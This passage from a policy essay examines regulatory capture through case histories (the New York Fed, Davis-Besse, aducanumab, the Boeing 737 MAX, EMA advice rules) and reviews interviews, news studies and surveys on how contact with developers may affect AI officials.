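The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The published excerpts are also selective, since Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to publish. If the Santander deal was legal, it isn't obvious what the supervisors should have done about it.

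The recordings are still unusually informative because they show what supervisors said before anyone knew the outcome. The senior supervisor at Goldman had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the deal, so a lack of information doesn't explain the mild response. He may have thought that the problem was tolerable, that his team had no power to do more, or that a confrontation wasn't worth the trouble. GAO describes the last possibility as one way a bank can capture its examiners. The bank makes disagreement unpleasant and cooperation rewarding, so examiners avoid disagreements they ought to have.

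Both accounts suggest that an examiner's managers can matter as much as the bank. More recently, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) cited FDIC examiners who said that managers sometimes changed their reports without consulting them or recording why. The FDIC has since introduced procedures requiring managers to consult the examination team before making substantial changes.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another banking regulator, was less willing to change. According to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019), it agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five, and didn't require examiners to document the internal discussions or conversations with banks that led to major decisions. Without such records, nobody can later tell whether the evidence changed, the examiner's tolerance for risk changed, or a manager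 overruled the examiner. AI testing bodies could avoid this problem by keeping each draft of a finding and the reason for each change.

### Who has to rotate

The prospect of rotation made the Argentine loan officers more candid, but regulators differ on which staff must rotate. The FDIC limits the examiner in charge of a large bank to five years and the examiner in charge of a small bank to two consecutive examinations. But it sets no such limit for the case managers of large banks, who review draft examination reports and strongly influence what happens next. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do require comparable staff to rotate, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

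Banking Dive quotes GAO's warning that long-serving case managers "risk developing close relationships with institution management". GAO recommended rotating them. The FDIC disagreed, but GAO stood by the recommendation, which was still open in June 2026 according to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's letter to the FDIC's chairman. GAO argues that long assignments could compromise a case manager's independence, which is weaker than showing that they have.

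The gap may matter more than it seems, because case managers review the work of the people who do rotate. A new examiner could notice a problem at a bank that everyone else had stopped seeing, then send the report to a case manager who has dealt with the same executives for a decade. If AI testing bodies adopt rotation, it would make sense to rotate the people who edit and approve findings as well as those who run the tests.

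The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant. Even a limit that long has drawbacks. Nuclear plants differ in design, age and history, and an inspector who leaves takes informal knowledge with them, such as which pump has always vibrated and which manager plays down problems. Many plants are also remote, so a rotation can mean moving a whole family, which makes the job harder to fill.

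These limits range from two examinations to seven years, and no evidence shows which is best. A good limit probably depends on how long it takes to learn the job. In AI, knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within a year, so rotating a tester would lose less of that kind of knowledge than rotating a nuclear inspector would. But the tester would lose touch with people at the company, and learning whom to ask and believe may take longer.

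### A later date for Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC warned operators about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. It wanted the plants at highest risk to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but they instead agreed to let the company wait until 16 February.

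When workers examined the lid that spring, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that staff had in effect required absolute proof that the plant was unsafe before they would close it. The chairman disputed these conclusions and defended the decision as a judgement about safety.

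If the inspector general was right, the NRC came to tolerate more risk without changing any numerical limit. A regulator that requires its own staff to prove a plant is dangerous, instead of requiring the company to prove it is safe, will leave the plant running when the evidence is unclear. An AI official faces a similar choice about the burden of proof when a developer asks to release a model before a test is complete.

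But the NRC's estimate of the risk was also wrong. Its staff were thinking about cracked nozzles and didn't know that the lid itself was corroding. FirstEnergy had given them false information about the condition of the lid and its past inspections, and in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC depended on the company for information and may also have been concerned about the company's finances, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

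Davis-Besse is also a weak example of capture through daily contact, because officials at headquarters made the decision. The resident inspectors made a different mistake. A 2004 GAO report found that NRC inspectors had known about several warning signs, including boric acid deposits, but hadn't recognised how serious they were. The NRC considered the plant well run, which probably made the signs easier to dismiss.

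The corrosion had been developing for years before anyone argued about when to inspect. Inspecting at the end of December would have revealed the hole about seven weeks earlier, but an inspector who understood the deposits could have prevented much of the damage. The inspectors were at the plant every day and had the chance to see the evidence, but they also needed the expertise to interpret it and a reason to doubt the plant's good reputation.

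## Two case histories: the drug aducanumab and the Boeing 737 MAX

Congressional investigators have reconstructed two other disputed safety decisions in detail. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, after some of its staff spent a year analysing the trial data with the company. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

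Critics cite both cases as examples of officials who got too close to a company. They may be right about aducanumab, but with the 737 MAX, the FAA officials who most needed to talk to Boeing's engineers may have talked to them too little.

### A year of joint work on aducanumab

Aducanumab removes plaques of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain. To test whether it also slows patients' mental decline, Biogen ran two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in 20 countries, according to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both early because an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that, in later data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, but ENGAGE showed less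 benefit.

That spring Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the findings at a conference with Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA described the data as incomplete and partly contradictory, and the two sides agreed to analyse them together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year, including more than 40 meetings of a joint working group. Nobody knows the true number, because the FDA didn't keep a full record. A reviewer in its neurology division said Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

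The FDA's statisticians were part of the group at first. In September 2019, their reviewer told colleagues that the evidence of effectiveness did not meet the legal standard. The statisticians were no longer invited from about October, after they had raised concerns about the analyses.

Biogen applied for approval in July 2020. The FDA normally briefs its advisory committee of outside experts in a document separate from the company's, but this time Dunn's office and Biogen wrote one document together. Only the FDA's cancer office had done this before, in nine cases where there was broad agreement about the drug. The joint drafting let Biogen see the FDA's responses to its arguments early, and the FDA once asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written into the company's section. The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

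In November, ten of the eleven outside experts voted against aducanumab and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead. This route allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a substitute measure, such as the amount of plaque, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Dunn had told the outside experts in November that the FDA was not using plaque in this way, and the agency had written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA didn't ask either the outside experts or the internal council about accelerated approval. Most of the senior officials at the decisive briefing supported approval, but the head of the statistics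 office objected that the evidence didn't justify any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June and gave Biogen until 2029 to complete a trial confirming that it worked.

Officials had to decide whether the drug slowed decline under the ordinary route, but only whether removing plaque would probably do so under the accelerated route. An official could therefore have gone from opposing approval to supporting it without changing their mind about either trial.

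### The FDA's defence and the European refusal

An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, concluded that the contacts with Biogen were appropriate because patients had so few treatments and Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run". But it also found that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects, and that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when the agency's own staff disagreed. The House committees replied that the FDA agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to judge how good the EMERGE result was.

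After the congressional report came out, the FDA maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). The FDA told ABC News that it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and was already making changes in line with the report's recommendations, according to Good Morning America.

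The FDA justified relying on plaque by citing trials of aducanumab and two similar drugs, and said that some of the data had arrived after the experts' vote. This part of its defence has held up fairly well. One of the two similar drugs, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a 1,795-person trial reported in autumn 2022. But gantenerumab, another drug that targets plaque, failed in two trials reported that autumn, so removing plaque doesn't guarantee a benefit.

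The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended against approving aducanumab in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. Japan's regulator didn't approve the drug either. But the European decision may not show what the FDA would have decided without the joint work, because European assessors may require stronger evidence for this type of drug. In 2024 the EMA also recommended against lecanemab, which the FDA had fully approved a year earlier, and reversed itself only some months later. If the European standard is higher, some of the disagreement over aducanumab had nothing to do with Biogen's meetings at the FDA.

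It may never become clear whether aducanumab works. According to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, saying it needed to reprioritise its resources. Biogen also ended the confirmatory trial, so officials on both sides of the argument lost the chance to learn who was right.

### Experts who advise first and assess later

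The EMA also has close contact with companies. It has already given scientific advice on trial design for about two thirds of the medicines submitted to it. In *EMA takes note of the European Ombudsman's decision on pre-submission activities*, the agency argues that this advice keeps patients out of substandard trials and prevents good medicines from failing because of poor testing.

The agency also told the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, that 15% of developers who followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all developers. This difference could exist because the advice led to better trials, because assessors were more lenient towards trials they had helped to plan, or because more competent companies were more likely to take advice.

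The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, began an inquiry in 2017 into whether earlier dealings with a company could influence the later assessment. The EMA already used different members of its own staff to give advice and to assess medicines, but some of the experts on its committees, many of whom come from national regulators, did both. Two "coordinators" lead the advice on a medicine, and two "rapporteurs" lead the assessment of it. In about 10% of the evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had been a coordinator for the same medicine, and in one evaluation each year both had.

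The EMA replied that some fields have few qualified experts and that committees make the decisions. Nearly all the national authorities and drug companies that responded to a consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate, but many academics and civil society groups disagreed.

In the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, O'Reilly accepted that the EMA's committee can overrule its rapporteurs. But rapporteurs write the drafts that the committee discusses, and people who have told a company how to run a trial may be reluctant to say later that the trial was inadequate. Such reluctance would fit the experiments in which people who had committed themselves to an opinion looked for ways to defend it. O'Reilly was concerned about the risk of bias and the public's perception of it, but her decision doesn't identify any medicine that received a biased assessment.

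She closed the case with suggestions rather than orders:

- The EMA should separate advisers from assessors as far as possible.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in advising on the medicine.
- The EMA should publish its reasons for any exception, along with a log of its earlier contacts with the company and the names of the experts involved.

In November 2019 the EMA agreed to make the separation formal "to the greatest extent possible", according to Mezher (2019), *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*. It took longer to change its appointment rules. *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (European Medicines Agency, 2025), revised in February 2025, says that in principle a former coordinator should not become a rapporteur for the same product. The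 EMA can make an exception when nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two posts, rapporteur or co-rapporteur.

Under a rule like this, someone outside Dunn's working group would have led the assessment of aducanumab, and Biogen could still have had its meetings. An AI testing body could similarly have one team help a developer repair its safeguards and another test them afterwards. The EMA's worry about scarce experts would apply even more strongly, since a small institute might have only three or four people who can do either job.

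### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law has long allowed the FAA to appoint private individuals to do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, the engineers who did this used to deal directly with FAA specialists. From 2009 the FAA instead authorised a unit of Boeing employees, chosen and managed by the company, to judge whether Boeing had met the FAA's rules. While Boeing was developing the MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. The congressional report on the crashes lists "conflicted representation" as one of the five main factors (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

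The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, and its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier versions. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. At first MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move that part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This version relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

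The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change.

The training officials had already agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to avoid a simulator training requirement, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA imposed one. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

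The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

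The report also cites Boeing's own 2016 survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a later survey of the FAA's own safety staff, many respondents thought that their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. Neither survey shows how often pressure changed a finding. The pressure on Boeing's representatives is also poor evidence of how friendly contact affects a civil servant, because it came from their employer. They were more like the auditors in Gujarat whom the factories chose and paid.

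### Between the two crashes

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

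This is one of the few cases where the record contains both the regulator's risk estimate and its decision. FAA officials did not think the unrepaired aircraft was safe, but they tolerated the danger for a few months because they expected pilots who had received the warning to cope. They were wrong about the pilots, so they underestimated the short-term risk. They also chose to accept a risk they could have removed by grounding the aircraft.

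Other regulators are a less useful comparison for the MAX than they were for aducanumab. European officials relied heavily on the FAA's work when they accepted the aircraft in 2017, so they inherited its mistakes. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, the EU did so on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA said it had been waiting for data linking the two crashes. A delay of a day or two is weak evidence about any regulator's independence. The Europeans later reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

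### Trusting the people who build it

Years before the MAX, the sociologist John Downer explained why the FAA relies on manufacturers. In *Trust and technology* (2010), he argues that regulators can't fully assess something as complex as an airliner by reading documents and watching tests. Judging whether a test is realistic enough or an assumption is sensible takes tacit knowledge, which people mostly acquire by working on the technology. The FAA therefore delegates these questions to the manufacturer's engineers and assesses whether it can trust them.

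If Downer is right, delegation isn't necessarily a sign of capture, and regulators couldn't abolish it by hiring cleverer staff. They need contact with engineers to learn which ones are careful and honest. But friendship and shared background seem most likely to mislead regulators when they are judging people. Boeing's long record of building safe aircraft gave the FAA a good reason to trust it, but didn't show how the company would behave when it was racing to catch up with Airbus.

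Downer's argument explains the extent of the FAA's delegation better than it explains the failure of MCAS. It doesn't take years of tacit knowledge to see the danger of letting a system repeatedly push an aircraft's nose down based on one sensor. An FAA engineer who had known the final design could have questioned it, but the information never reached the right engineer. The 2009 change had made this more likely by putting Boeing's managers between FAA specialists and the people whose judgement the FAA was trusting.

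Congress seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. A law passed in December 2020 restored the FAA's say over whom manufacturers appoint to these units and required it to assign its own safety advisers to the appointees. Congress therefore responded to an apparent case of capture by giving the regulator more direct contact with manufacturers' engineers, on the regulator's terms. Officials who oversee AI also depend on developers' staff to explain new models, so it may matter whether they can question the engineers directly or have to go through a company's policy team.

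### Contact and its rivals

In the aducanumab case, Dunn's office had the most contact with Biogen and was the most enthusiastic about the drug, as the theory of cultural capture predicts. But Dunn's office may have sought the contact because it was already enthusiastic. Dunn proposed the formal meeting soon after hearing about the new findings, and that meeting led to the joint work. The statisticians formed their doubts while they still belonged to the working group, so a lack of contact can't explain their scepticism.

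The reviewers also split by profession. According to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, the FDA's clinical review called the EMERGE result "exceptionally persuasive", while its statistical review questioned whether EMERGE still counted as a well-controlled trial with a positive result. Clinicians and statisticians might have disagreed in this way even without any contact with Biogen.

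Pressure from patients is a serious rival explanation. More than six million Americans have Alzheimer's, and most patients, caregivers and advocates welcomed the approval, according to *Aducanumab Therapy to Treat Alzheimer's Disease*. In its internal review, the FDA gave the lack of treatments as a reason for working so closely with Biogen. The outside experts also knew about this need and still voted no, but they wouldn't have had to answer to patients for a refusal.

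The law also mattered, because without accelerated approval, the FDA would have had to claim that the drug slowed decline in order to approve it. Deadlines played a smaller part. In October 2020 Dunn decided that his office couldn't settle its dispute with the statisticians without delaying the experts' meeting. A staff shortage is an unlikely cause, since the reviewers said they spent an unusually large amount of time and effort on the drug.

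The contact probably had its largest effect on whose opinions counted. It let Biogen help write the briefing document and coincided with the removal of the main sceptics from the working group. Even this effect was limited, because the outside experts read the slanted document and still rejected the drug. The approval came from senior officials outside Dunn's office, including the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres. They may have trusted his office's recommendation, or been willing to take a risk on a drug for a disease with so few treatments.

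For the MAX, delegation and thin staffing explain more. Congress had repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work, and in 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all of it itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The congressional report says that "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme, and that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Officials would have lacked that information even if they had no friends at Boeing.

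Two other disputes in the report better fit the idea that contact makes regulators lenient. FAA managers sided with Boeing against several of their own specialists over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, and again over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither problem caused the MAX crashes. The managers had heard the specialists' objections, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their decisions. They may have been protecting a relationship with Boeing, or thought the remaining risk was too small to justify an expensive change.

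Politics may also have influenced how investigators described both cases. Democratic staff wrote the report on the MAX, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. House Democrats also ran the aducanumab investigation. Both reports draw on hundreds of thousands of pages of records, so their chronologies are more reliable than their explanations.

### Cases that nobody investigates

Congress investigated these decisions because something had gone wrong or looked suspicious. Suppose a regulator works closely with the company on 50 of the 500 products it reviews, and 4% of its decisions turn out badly with or without close contact. There will be 2 bad decisions with close contact and 18 without. If investigators choose those 2, they'll find many meetings behind each, and readers will naturally blame the meetings. Even if close contact had halved the failure rate, there would still be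 one such case, and it would look just as bad.

The aducanumab case is hard to compare with other drug reviews. The FDA's cancer office had used joint briefing documents nine times without provoking a comparable investigation, but nobody has published a study of how those decisions turned out. The 115 contacts are also hard to interpret without a count for ordinary drugs. The best available benchmark is FDA reviewers' opinion that the collaboration was atypical.

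Some benefits of contact leave almost no trace. A company may drop a dangerous product after an early conversation with a regulator and never apply for approval. An official visiting a factory may notice a fault that the engineers fix the same week. Excessive caution rarely leads to hearings either, because patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually don't know that it would have helped them.

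The log of earlier contacts that the EMA promised O'Reilly could eventually support a fairer comparison. Researchers could check whether medicines whose developers met assessors often later needed more safety warnings or withdrawals than similar medicines whose developers met them rarely. They would have to account for difficult products requiring more meetings. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019), the advice becomes public only once a medicine can go on sale. If so, the comparison would also leave out products that the agency turned down.

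## What interviews, surveys and news analysis say about AI officials

Investigators reconstructed the aducanumab and 737 MAX decisions from internal memos and emails. Researchers who study AI policy rarely have such records, so they have mostly relied on interviews, news reports and surveys. These sources show what people worry about and what officials think of AI, but much less about how contact with developers affects an official's judgement.

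### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of industry influence on American AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. The other four were with experts at European and British policy organisations. The researchers didn't contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of interviewees includes no regulator or government tester.

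Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners or briefings | 13 |
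| Academic capture | Companies shape research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to technical expertise or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, for example by sponsoring it | 7 |

These numbers measure concern, so they don't show that agenda-setting changed twice as many decisions as status did, or that either changed any. Agenda-setting is also a broad category. It covers workshops for officials, voluntary safety policies that later become the model for regulation, and warnings about losing a race with China, so almost anyone could think of an example.

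Most of the interviewees did not believe American AI policy was captured at the time, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. Without agreement on what regulation is for, it's hard to say when a policy has gone against the public interest.

A few remarks are about contact itself. The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices, some of which companies pay for, sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The experts may be correcting politicians' mistakes, or they may be bringing the industry's tolerance for risk with them. The same person recalled a hearing where staff from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, which makes it hard for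 an official to accept one without the other.

None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thinks bank regulators identified with bankers. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when hardly any officials had worked with developers for long, and they didn't include the officials who had.

The interviewees were much more worried about companies withholding information than about companies sending too much. Only one mentioned information overload, the problem at the centre of Wagner's theory. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a later study of written submissions, also found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies.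 In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

However, public comments are only part of what officials hear. A company that talks to an agency every week may have little reason to put its best evidence in a public comment.

### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings with regulators, the revolving door and misleading studies, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and attempts to get around the law, mainly on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Sixteen articles included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 included complaints about red tape.

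The results depend heavily on who chose the articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum because the articles were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles researchers had shared and 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%.

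Neither group is a measure of how often companies lobby. The team selected Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "antitrust", "regulation" or the name of a large technology company, which probably favoured stories about legal disputes. News coverage also favours conflict and famous names. A journalist might report that a former minister has joined an AI company, but is unlikely to write about a government tester's weekly call with a safety engineer. Regular contact of this kind, which matters most here, is therefore the least likely to be reported.

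Deciding what counts as capture also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. One of the mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", where officials repeat the industry's position and ignore or play down others. Such an official may have learned the position from a company or held it for decades, and readers can rarely tell which from a news report.

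Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but justifying that would take stronger evidence than these articles provide. Their list of mechanisms is still a useful guide to what an investigator might look for in an agency's records.

### What surveys have asked officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. The first had 524 respondents in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second had 504 a year later.

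Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It grew from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Each survey used a new sample, so the results don't show which individuals changed their minds.

Few of these officials can have met regularly with AI developers, yet their views changed a great deal in one year. A researcher who followed only a group of AI testers over the same period and saw them become more worried could easily have attributed the change to their meetings with developers. To judge the effect of those meetings, the researcher would also need to know how much other officials' views had changed.

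The surveys also suggest that officials with similar beliefs about AI's risks can differ in their willingness to act on them. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's harms and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. They may tolerate less risk from AI or have more faith in government. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured support for policies, not how much risk officials would accept without them.

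More recent work covers state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI becomes a partisan issue. Its corresponding author, Daniel Schiff, also worked on the experiment that emailed legislators about AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in state AI committ­ees' reports with those in the research literature. It notes that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. Committee reports help, but they record what a group agreed to publish, which can hide large disagreements about acceptable risk.

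The British evidence is older. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, reports that 6% of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI.

None of these surveys appears to have followed the same officials over time or measured how much contact they had with developers. The surveys cover politicians, most of whom deal with AI only occasionally. No comparable survey seems to exist for the staff of the British and American testing bodies or the EU's AI Office.

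### Contact that raises the alarm

Regular contact with developers could also make officials more cautious, although the worry so far has been that it makes them too relaxed. Many people who work on safety at AI companies think the technology could be catastrophic. An official who meets them every week may come to share that view, and may also see dangerous capabilities before the public does.

If the developers' evidence is good, the official's higher estimate is an improvement. But an official could also absorb a community's fears the way Kwak thinks regulators absorbed bankers' confidence.

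The effect may depend on whom the official meets. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One of their interviewees described executives who claim that anyone who really understands AI isn't afraid of it. A government tester who talks to a company's safety researchers could therefore become more worried, while a minister who talks to its lobbyists becomes less worried.

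The closest evidence that meetings can spread alarm comes from campaigners. In September 2024, ControlAI, a group that wants limits on superintelligent AI, began briefing British parliamentarians about the risk of human extinction (*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*). More than 100 parliamentarians now support its *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* calculates how many meetings led to a signature, excluding politicians who signed without a meeting.

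That is a sensible precaution, but politicians who agree to a meeting may already be worried. A signature also doesn't show whether the meeting raised a politician's estimate of the risk, lowered their tolerance for it, or let them support a policy they already liked. ControlAI's staff have no product to sell, so politicians may trust them either more or less than they would trust a developer.

A more cynical version of the argument is that developers encourage alarm because strict rules would hurt their smaller rivals. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety. According to Wei and colleagues, this is what most commentators on AI mean by regulatory capture.

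Their interviewees were less convinced. Most worried that industry influence would make regulation too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Two were sceptical. One said that AI developers weren't yet trying to protect their market position because they hadn't found a way to make money, though that reason is less convincing now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The third, the former congressional staffer, thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

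In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, publicly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

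The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't help a rival just above the threshold or show whether Anthropic's warnings are accurate. The claim about state regulation looks weaker. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than the year before, according to Hatz and colleagues, and local officials' support for regulation had also risen sharply by then. Fortune (2026) reports that states are also looking at how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe. The company may have influenced particular laws, including California's, but it is unlikely to have caused all of this activity.

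### Capture as an accusation

Companies and politicians can also use accusations of capture to resist regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies and investors making these accusations are sincere. They cite Adler's study of Boston's taxi trade, which found that describing the existing rules as captured helped to legitimise deregulation. Sacks came from venture capital, which invests in the start-ups he was defending. His background doesn't make him wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its warnings wrong, but his accusation needs the same proof that Carpenter and Moss demand of any other.

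Even a well-founded fear of capture doesn't settle how much regulation there should be. Dickinson argues that hasty laws to protect the public from AI could expose the public to capture, which he considers a subtler and more lasting danger. He thinks AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball adds that other groups would lobby a central regulator too. Licensed professionals, for example, might demand that a human in their field review an AI system's work. These are reasons to design an AI regulator carefully, but the same conditions could also let companies shape voluntary standards or prevent regulation altogether.

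### What a panel survey would need to ask

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly. One that studies how contact with developers affects AI officials should begin before the meetings start, and it should measure the officials' risk estimates and risk tolerance separately. Asking whether they are "concerned about AI" would mix the two.

To measure officials' estimates of risk, researchers could give them a set of test results and ask how likely the model is to contribute within a year to a specific harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. They shouldn't ask whether the model ought to be released. To measure tolerance, researchers could state the risk and ask whether officials would object to the release. Officials would read that independent experts put the chance of such an attack at 3%, that the model has certain benefits, and that the developer wants to release it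 next week. Researchers could vary the percentage to find the point at which the answer changes.

If officials believe the stated risk of 3%, a change in their answers over time must come from something other than their estimate of the risk. Some won't believe it, so researchers should also ask what officials think the real risk is. They should ask what standard officials are applying, since that can change too.

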